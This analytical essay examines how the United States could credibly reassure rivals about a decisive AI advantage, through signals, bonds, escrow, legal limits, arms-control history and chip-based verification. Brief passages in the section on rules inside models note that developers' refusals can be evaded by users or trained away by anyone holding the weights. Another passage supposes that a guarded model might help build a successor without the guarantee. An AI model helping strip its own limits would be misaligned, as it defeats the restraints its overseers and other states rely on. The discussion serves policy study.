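A promise would work as well as the bond if breaking it brought a loss of 110, but Patell and Guest doubt that breaking any promise would bring so large a loss. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with them. Its leaders might still prefer prosperity and a good reputation to ruling as tyrants over a hostile world, but Patell and Guest think this motive is probably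 too weak to rely on.

The bond of 110 makes even an aggressive leader hold back. Because both kinds of leader post the bond and hold back, the rival never learns which kind it faced. The rival doesn't need to know, as long as someone can still take the bond from a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful.

In the appendices, a signal can distinguish the two kinds of leader only if the aggressive one also expects to lose by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up. With these numbers, the expected loss from holding back would have to be at least 50 and the penalty for exploitation at least 150. The aggressive leader would then refuse to send the signal and accept immediate war, which would reveal its type but also bring about the war the signal was supposed to prevent.

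The appendix on reducible costs also assumes that a leader loses its bond if its rival attacks. If the United States had posted a bond of 110, it would then lose 160 in a preventive war instead of 50. A real agreement would need a rule for returning the bond to the victim of an attack, since otherwise posting it would increase the loss that the rival could threaten to inflict.

### Signals when less is at stake

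The same four signals are more useful against everyday misunderstandings. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied them to AI in general. They were concerned with miscalculation and unintended escalation, and gave examples of each signal:

- A government ties its hands when it votes for a rule in an international body or publicly promises to test its models.
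- It sinks costs when it builds large testing facilities or makes developers register their algorithms.
- It takes on installment costs when it agrees to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centres.
- It takes on reducible costs when it invests in models whose workings people can interpret, which is expensive at first but may pay off later.

Most of these would not hold back an aggressive state on the verge of a decisive advantage. Chip accounting could still help, even though an installment cost reveals nothing in Patell and Guest's game. If a government shares the figures, its rival learns something about how much computing power the government has, and that information is useful whatever it cost to provide.

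Imbrie, Daniels and Toner studied signals about military AI, about "democratic AI" that respects privacy and civil liberties, and about companies' release of language models. They found that a signal can have worse consequences for its sender than intended. American statements about democratic AI could alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies also send signals, sometimes unintentionally, and their interests may differ from those of their home country. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a signal can be powerful when governments and companies send it together.

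Governments also have to decide how to reveal a capability and through which channel, since openness can conflict with security. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner therefore recommend practising signals in exercises with allies and competitors. The United States could learn from an exercise that Chinese officials read a gesture quite differently from how it was meant, before relying on that gesture in practice.

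### When intentions change

In CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), Daniels discussed President Biden's new executive order on AI and stressed the importance of clear signals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A foreign government that had taken the order as evidence of American intentions would have had to reassess those intentions after about fifteen months.

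Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival could tolerate. Suppose a restrained leader has probability *p* of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival expects to lose 200*p* by waiting and 50 by attacking, so it waits only if *p* is at most 0.25.

This limit applies to fewer cases than the appendix suggests. With a bond of 110, a leader that turned aggressive would still hold back if exploitation were worth only 100 to it. The danger is a leader that values dominance at more than the bond, say at 150. The rival therefore has to guess how much dominance would be worth to American leaders who may not yet be in office, and a bigger bond leaves more room for error in that guess.

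### Diplomacy and rules inside the models

Patell and Guest don't expect any single measure to be enough, and recommend using several together. Diplomacy is the easiest to begin. Regular talks give a rival some evidence of American priorities, draw attention to benefits the rival would share, such as cures for diseases, and allow the two sides to negotiate stronger commitments. They also let American officials learn whether their assurances are working. Repeating an assurance helps a little with the risk that American intentions will change, because a new government that stopped repeating it would give the rival some warning. But an aggressive government could keep repeating the assurance until it had gained its advantage.

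The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which describe how they want their AI to behave. A model trained to follow this rule would refuse to help attack another state's independence, but developers would have to make the training work and then keep the rule in place. Users can often get current models to do what their developers forbade, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can cheaply train such refusals away. Limits built into AI chips might be harder to remove, but could take several years to develop.

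The government itself might want the rule removed. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over its refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web reports that no American company had received the label before. On 26 March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

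A foreign government could draw either conclusion from this, because the company kept to its limits and a court gave it some protection, but the US government put it under heavy pressure. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in CNAS (2026), the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). A Chinese official who read that would probably not rely on a company's specification to restrain the American military.

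### Limits on the president

Congress and the Pentagon could also make it harder for a president to use a decisive advantage suddenly or in secret. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and setting formal rules for who may use a model with its safeguards removed. The next president could replace those officials and rewrite any rules that Congress had not put into law.

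Many of the most threatening weapons would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's system for its most secret projects. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these and inform only a few members of Congress. Barring such waivers for AI-derived weapons would let more legislators object. However, a foreign government would see the new rule but not the weapons, and might conclude that the United States had something new to hide.

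Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, an attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. Several earlier bills to strengthen its role never became law, and their wording shows how easily a president could get round such a requirement. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, for example, would have covered combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A strike with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Presidents have also avoided existing limits by arguing that an operation did not amount to "hostilities", as the Obama administration did over Libya in 2011.

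Covert action leaves a wider gap. A president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and can sometimes delay even that notice until afterwards. Patell and Guest want Congress to set firm deadlines and inform more committees. This would make a secret strike more politically damaging, but an aggressive president might accept the damage in return for world dominance.

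### Putting something valuable in escrow

The United States could post the bond in escrow. It would hand money, chips or other assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment.

The parties would have to decide when the holder should return the deposit. If the date were fixed, an aggressive United States could wait until then to strike. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing something the owner can keep using. The United States could put a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit some years after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate a new settlement.

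The deposit would also have to be large enough. In the example it must exceed 100, but nobody knows how many dollars that represents when the prize is world dominance. Congress probably wouldn't approve a deposit large enough to matter to an aggressive government. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though a government bent on dominance seems unlikely to hold back to save them.

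Finally, a country with overwhelming power might take its deposit back by force. If the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, the United States would have to strike the holder and the rival at once, which is harder. This wouldn't help if the American advantage were large enough to make both strikes easy. Choosing a holder is also difficult, because a country strong enough to resist American pressure might be tempted to keep the chips.

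### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would go further by making trampling impossible, or very difficult, whatever a future government wanted. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that have them but always refuse to use them for trampling. A rival certain of such a guarantee would be completely reassured, even about future presidents.

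Patell and Guest describe several reasons why this is currently out of reach:

- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably.
- A rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and also rule out secret ones.
- A system that refused to design weapons might still produce research that people could turn into weapons.
- A system that kept to the guarantee might help build a successor that did not.

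Having each system refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee might solve the last problem. But this would make the rule very hard for anyone to change, including developers who needed to correct a mistake. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in a bad rule.

The limits could instead be built into the weapons. Patell and Guest borrow the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can't fire unless an enemy has attacked. Such weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal, because otherwise the United States could attack with the rest. Their sensors would also have to resist deception from both sides, since the United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

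A simpler lock would disable a missile when it entered a rival's airspace, because judging where a missile is should be easier than judging who started a war. But unless the lock opened after an attack, the missile couldn't be used to retaliate either, and the United States would have given up some of its deterrent to reassure its rival.

Under automatic degradation, a switch would cut the power to important military data centres, or lock other key assets, if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which any party could notify the UN Security Council of a serious violation and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would do far more damage here, since a rival could disable American forces by faking evidence of an American attack. The United States could also get around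 the switch by building new systems without it.

Patell and Guest present escrow, shields and automatic degradation as speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and far from obvious that it should.

### What doubt changes

All this assumes the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments would be less certain. They might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it against them. In the example, the rival attacks only if the probabilities of these three things, multiplied together, exceed 0.25.

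| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the United States gets one, if it is | Highest chance of exploitation at which the rival still waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of exploitation at 0.6. In the first row, American reassurance has to bring that estimate down to 0.25. In the second row, the estimate only has to fall to 0.51, which diplomacy and a few new laws might achieve. In the third row, the rival waits without any reassurance.

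Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is one reason for this doubt. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites another from Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help armies deceive each other more than it helps them see.

A rival might also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case a commitment would have to last only until the rival caught up. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finds that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall. This is only partly reassuring, because an aggressive leader could use its advantage to stop others from catching up, and the prospect of losing the lead would give it a reason to act quickly.

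Doubt may also fade as AI improves, which is when rivals would most need reassurance. Some of the measures could themselves reduce doubt. New rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think that such weapons are close, a risk that Patell and Guest acknowledge but think is probably worth taking. Suppose the rival starts in the second row with an estimate of 0.6, so that its overall chance of being trampled is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.29. A new American law lowers the 0.6 to 0.5 but raises the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 0.7 to 0.9. The overall chance rises to about 0.32, so the law has made an attack more likely. Measures that don't mention new weapons, such as general limits on the president's power to start a war, carry less of this risk.

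Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to Patell and Guest. Hendrycks and Khoja expect no state to trust a rival with superintelligence, but according to Patell and Guest, they never considered whether a state could build that trust deliberately. The example suggests that full trust may be unnecessary, because the rival only has to think that waiting is less dangerous than war.

Credible assurances could be useful even if preventive war is unlikely. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that they would also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. His argument applies to every developer, whereas Patell and Guest discuss only American commitments and leave open how China or a group of countries could make similar ones.

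## Biological and nuclear treaties and the limits of dual-use arms control

Most of the commitments that Patell and Guest propose would require a rival to trust the United States. Arms control needs less trust because each side accepts limits and checks that the other keeps them. With good enough checks, it should hardly matter whether a rival is fearful or opportunistic, since neither could expect to cheat unnoticed. But states rarely agree to limit their arms, and treaties on biological weapons, medium-range missiles and long-range nuclear forces all had serious problems.

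### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the problem to monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but one who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. The watching state offers better terms in their disputes as long as the first does not arm, and withdraws them if it detects cheating. Leaving out the lower value that states place on future gains, the first state complies if

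[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon before the next check, and *d* is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the largest reward the other state can offer, *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than after punishment, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

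Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.2, *R* is 30, *G* is 100 and *c* is 2. The expected gain from cheating is 18 and the expected loss is 6 + 24*d*, so monitoring needs at least a 50 percent chance of detecting the programme. If satellites and spies can achieve that, the states can make a deal without inspections. If a faster programme raised *p* to 0.25, monitoring would need a 69 percent chance.

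Now suppose that satellites and spies would detect the programme only 20 percent of the time, so the states need inspectors. Keeping the deal is worth 40 to the watching state. Attacking is worth 25 before inspectors arrive and more afterwards, because of what they learn.

| Value that each extra 10 points of detection adds to an attack | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection at which the watching state keeps the deal | Result |
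|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 70% | A deal is possible |
| 8 | 50% | 39% | No deal is possible |

In the second row, no level of inspection works. Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also tempt the inspecting state to attack, so the other state would refuse them.

In the model, some deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. A victim that sees the cheating at once is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm. But they assume that detected cheating leads to punishment, and that monitoring may miss violations but does not produce false alarms. In practice, governments argue about whether a violation took place and sometimes leave violations unpunished.

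Coe and Vaynman's most vivid case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off between transparency and security, full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That is too confident, because the United States might have kept trying to remove Saddam even after inspectors found nothing.

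Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build, usually in plain view. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections to keep watch on Germany, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its own military stocks had fallen. That would give France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

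### Two ways in which a technology can be dual-use

Katzke and Futerman draw on a related theory by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, which explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. Vaynman and Volpe instead consider how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which they call integration. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets about other weapons and products when the technology is widely used.

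| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: treaties rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear fuel production: treaties need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" for treaties |

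Vaynman and Volpe sorted 29 cases, covering 24 weapons technologies, into these four groups. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and only one of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled whether a spacecraft was meant as a weapon, but American officials feared that inspections would expose secrets about satellites their forces and companies relied on.

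Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in the code, and armies and companies will use similar software for almost everything. Great powers are also unlikely to accept limits on a technology whose military value they can't yet predict, according to War on the Rocks. However, the theory has not really been tested on anything like AI. Its cases are weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and they exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does.

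Katzke and Futerman accept this forecast for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect such a project to be easy to recognise, and they argue that no economy could depend on a system that nobody had built. States could also limit what inspectors learn by keeping the computers that train such a system away from those that run military AI. This separation seems practical. Their claim about the economy is weaker. AI companies sell each new model and also use it to help build the next one, so the last model before superintelligence might be a product that millions of people already use.

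### Three treaties

| | Biological Weapons Convention | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 1975 | 1988–2019 | 2011–2026 |
| **Limits** | No biological weapons | No American or Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side |
| **Checks** | No routine inspections | Inspections until 2001, and satellites throughout | Exchanges of data, up to 18 inspections a year, and satellites |

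### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention lets states keep dangerous microbes for vaccines, protective research and other peaceful purposes. The same laboratory can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends and how much of a microbe it produces. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

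The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

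Detection failed first, as both theories would predict, and enforcement was then weak. Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's evidence with Mikhail Gorbachev mostly in private, to avoid damaging relations with him. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process.

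The Soviet programme may have grown partly out of fear. Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited American sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme. The United States, Britain and Russia then visited one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years because the three governments could not agree on access to military sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, saying that inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats.

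The existence of the Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that states would not agree to a treaty without inspections if they had no other way to detect cheating. American leaders had a reason to sign anyway, since they had given up their own biological weapons in 1969, partly because they thought the weapons had little military use. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention's poor performance as support for their theory. But they would also have counted the absence of a treaty as support, so this case is a weak test.

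### The INF Treaty

The negotiations that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fit Coe and Vaynman's theory well. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

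In the second round, American officials suggested monitoring only one missile factory in each country. A sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987 and had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned.

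In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had first tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In 2019 Russia put its missile on display, but American officials stayed away because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it.

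The United States left the treaty that August and about two weeks later tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher in the same family as those in Romania. The Pentagon said the two systems were different, but the test made Russia's complaint look less far-fetched.

American intelligence had detected what it considered a Russian violation of the INF Treaty, but five years of complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States also left because the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned ranges. The dispute with Russia exposes a gap in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, which covers whether weapons can pass as civilian technology but not whether a banned weapon can pass as a permitted one. Military AI would raise the same difficulty, because a drone that needs a human's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't.

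### New START

New START managed the trade-off with simple precautions. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, for example, but the host could cover them to hide their design. The treaty also set limits high enough that small violations would matter little. Coe and Vaynman point out that capping a state at a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less if the state already had a hundred. A ban on superintelligence would be more like the limit of zero, since one hidden project might be decisive.

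Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also cited Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases, which he accused the West of assisting. This may have been a pretext, but it is the fear Coe and Vaynman describe. The war had made inspections look more dangerous, although the missiles and the inspection rules had not changed.

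New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year after it expired if Washington did the same. Trump did not accept, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called arms control without China "impossible" (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries' nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

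The two sides had already shown that they could verify New START, so it ended because of politics and a third power. Vaynman and Volpe classify long-range missiles as among the easiest weapons to limit. They say that their theory holds other influences constant, so the treaty's end does not refute it. But it does show that easy monitoring can help states sign a treaty but not be enough to keep it in force.

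### Other evidence against the two theories

The two theories explain one of their main supporting cases differently. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles in SALT I without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because both countries had moved their missiles into underground silos while space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

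Chemical weapons are a more awkward case because peaceful chemistry looks much like weapons work and the chemical industry reaches into most of the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes factory inspections, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. Vaynman and Volpe keep chemical weapons out of the dead zone because armies used them for only a few purposes. By that standard, biological weapons should be outside the dead zone too, but Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in it. Treating the two alike would either place a treaty with working inspections in the dead zone or remove the flawed biological weapons treaty, their one exception, from it.

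The chemical convention is encouraging for AI because it shows that inspectors can work inside an important civilian industry if governments and companies agree on rules to protect trade secrets. But inspectors can look for the particular ingredients and equipment that a chemical plant needs, and software may have no equivalent.

New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes a book in which Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leaders or social unrest, can make arms control possible and affects how intrusive inspections are. The Soviet decision on INF inspections fits this argument, since it came soon after Gorbachev took power and began to question what his generals told him.

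### What keeps an agreement in force

A treaty is most likely to last while each side prefers it to an arms race. By the time the INF Treaty ended, both Russia and the United States had reasons to want the missiles it banned, because neighbours or rivals outside the treaty had them. Inspections can show that a state is complying, but they can't make compliance worthwhile. A deal in which one side gives up something now for a later benefit is especially fragile, because the other side may lose interest once it has received its share.

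Technology can also advance beyond what a treaty covers. New START did not cover Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile or its nuclear-armed underwater drone, and changing its limits would have required a new agreement and US Senate approval. AI changes within months, so negotiators would need a way to update technical definitions without reopening the whole treaty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recommends limiting weapons that threaten nuclear deterrents only where states can monitor them well enough. For the other weapons, it recommends that states agree on behaviour to avoid. A rule against using AI to attack nuclear command systems, for instance, would not require inspecting software in advance, but the victim might not discover a violation until the damage was done.

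Treaty parties need a way to resolve disputes before either side has decided to leave. The INF Treaty had a commission for this, but it did not meet from 2003 until 2016, two years after the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation. The two sides had also never agreed on what evidence would settle a dispute over a missile's range. An AI treaty could specify such evidence, for example by naming the tests a disputed system must undergo and who may watch them. This would help resolve honest misunderstandings, though a government determined to keep a banned system could still refuse the test.

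States outside a treaty are the hardest problem for nuclear arms control today. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. This gap gives Beijing less reason to accept limits, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. But Washington may want enough weapons to deter both rivals at once, which Moscow could see as a threat. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, cites a proposal by New START's chief American negotiator for parallel talks with Russia and China, but regards such ideas as wishful thinking.

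Governments may also hesitate to ask for talks. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* explains that a government that seems too eager may face demands in other disputes, such as the war in Ukraine. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

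The naval treaties of the 1930s let members exceed their limits if a non-member's shipbuilding threatened them. Britain, France and the United States used such a clause in 1938, after Japan had left the treaty system and refused to disclose its plans for new battleships. The clause let them respond without abandoning the treaty, but it did not restrain Japan. A similar clause might persuade the United States and China to limit AI before every other country had agreed to. They would still need a way to tell how far a non-member's AI projects had advanced.

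## Verifying limits on AI through chips and computation

A government can start to assess a rival's AI progress by looking for the rival's chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore try to account for chips and how they are used. How much this helps depends on what the agreement limits.

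### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could cap the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. It could also ban certain capabilities, military uses or weapons.

| Limit | What inspectors have to find out | Whether counting chips helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | How many operations a run used | A great deal |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons | How a model performs on agreed tests | Partly, by showing that the developer has no other large model |
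| Military uses, such as choosing targets | Which data and instructions a model receives | Only if the model needs thousands of chips |
| Deployed weapons, such as drones that fire without approval | What the software inside the weapon does | Hardly at all |

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that checking most rules for large models requires inspectors to learn which models, data and code a developer really used, and then run the agreed tests on them. A military limit, for example, might forbid training on weapons data. Writing good rules is a separate problem, because a model can stay under a numerical limit and still be dangerous.

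Weapons in the field are harder to check. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence.

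Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead of chips, but electricity has too many other uses and stored algorithms take up too little space. Chips are easier to follow, but only in large numbers. Their working paper covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A much lower limit would bring inspectors into small firms and even private homes, and the paper's methods could not distinguish a small violation from a measurement error.

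Chip accounts would therefore not reveal whether a state had trained a small model, fine-tuned an existing one (trained it further for a special purpose), or copied a finished model into a weapon. Shavit (2023) acknowledged similar gaps in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early scheme for verifying training runs. Baker and colleagues add that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Counting chips thus suits an agreement on superintelligence much better than one on autonomous drones.

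### Declared and undeclared facilities

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, each state declares its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. Inspectors check that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules. They also look for anything the state left out, such as extra work at a known site or an entire hidden data centre.

A cheating state will choose the easiest route, so an agreement is only about as reliable as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, the state will hide a data centre, and the chance of catching it is 30 percent.

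In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on controlling new chips or finding hidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, covers all three tasks. According to the comparison, it combines inspectors, cameras and devices on or near the chips with a chip registry, satellites and protection for whistleblowers.

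Governments will want to exempt their military data centres. An exemption would give states an obvious place to cheat, but admitting inspectors would make the trade-off between transparency and security most severe.

### Following chips from the factory

A registry could record the owner and location of every new AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI chips. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. An agreement could require any factory they could not monitor to stop production.

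The registry would show where new chips went, but not how they were being used. It would also reveal to rivals where a country's computing power is. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than the contents of a model, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is less reassuring for a state that fears sabotage under MAIM, because rivals could use the registry to choose targets.

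A state could defeat the registry by diverting chips in transit or by stockpiling them before the agreement began. A secret factory for leading chips looks impossible today because it would be too large and complex to hide. Older chips are the main gap in the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

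Export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several checks on buyers of American chips. Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business is relatively established and not invasive. Live video tours of data centres, directed by an auditor, are also established but more invasive. Auditing how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer would be new. These checks apply only to buyers, however. Under an agreement with China, the United States would also have to open its own data centres to inspection, and China would have to open its chip factories.

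### How large a hidden data centre has to be

The length of a training run in seconds is

*C* / (*N* × *r*),

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips and *r* the useful operations each chip performs per second. Assume that *r* is 4 × 10¹⁴, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, might achieve in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips then takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days.

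| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What an observer might see | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 79 years | 289 days |

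To exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations on a training run, a cheating state needs either several years or a site that satellites have a good chance of finding. It can exceed a limit of 10²⁴ within a year using a container's worth of chips. Draft agreements differ by even more than this, with one by Aaron Scher and colleagues prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and two others setting the ban at 10²⁷. The stricter limit covers a larger number of dangerous models but is far harder to verify.

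Analysts can identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips can fit on about 2,000 square metres, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so one that does stands out. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all the smaller ones, although his sample included only four of these. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Satellite monitoring is available now, needs no permission and reveals only what a rival could already photograph.

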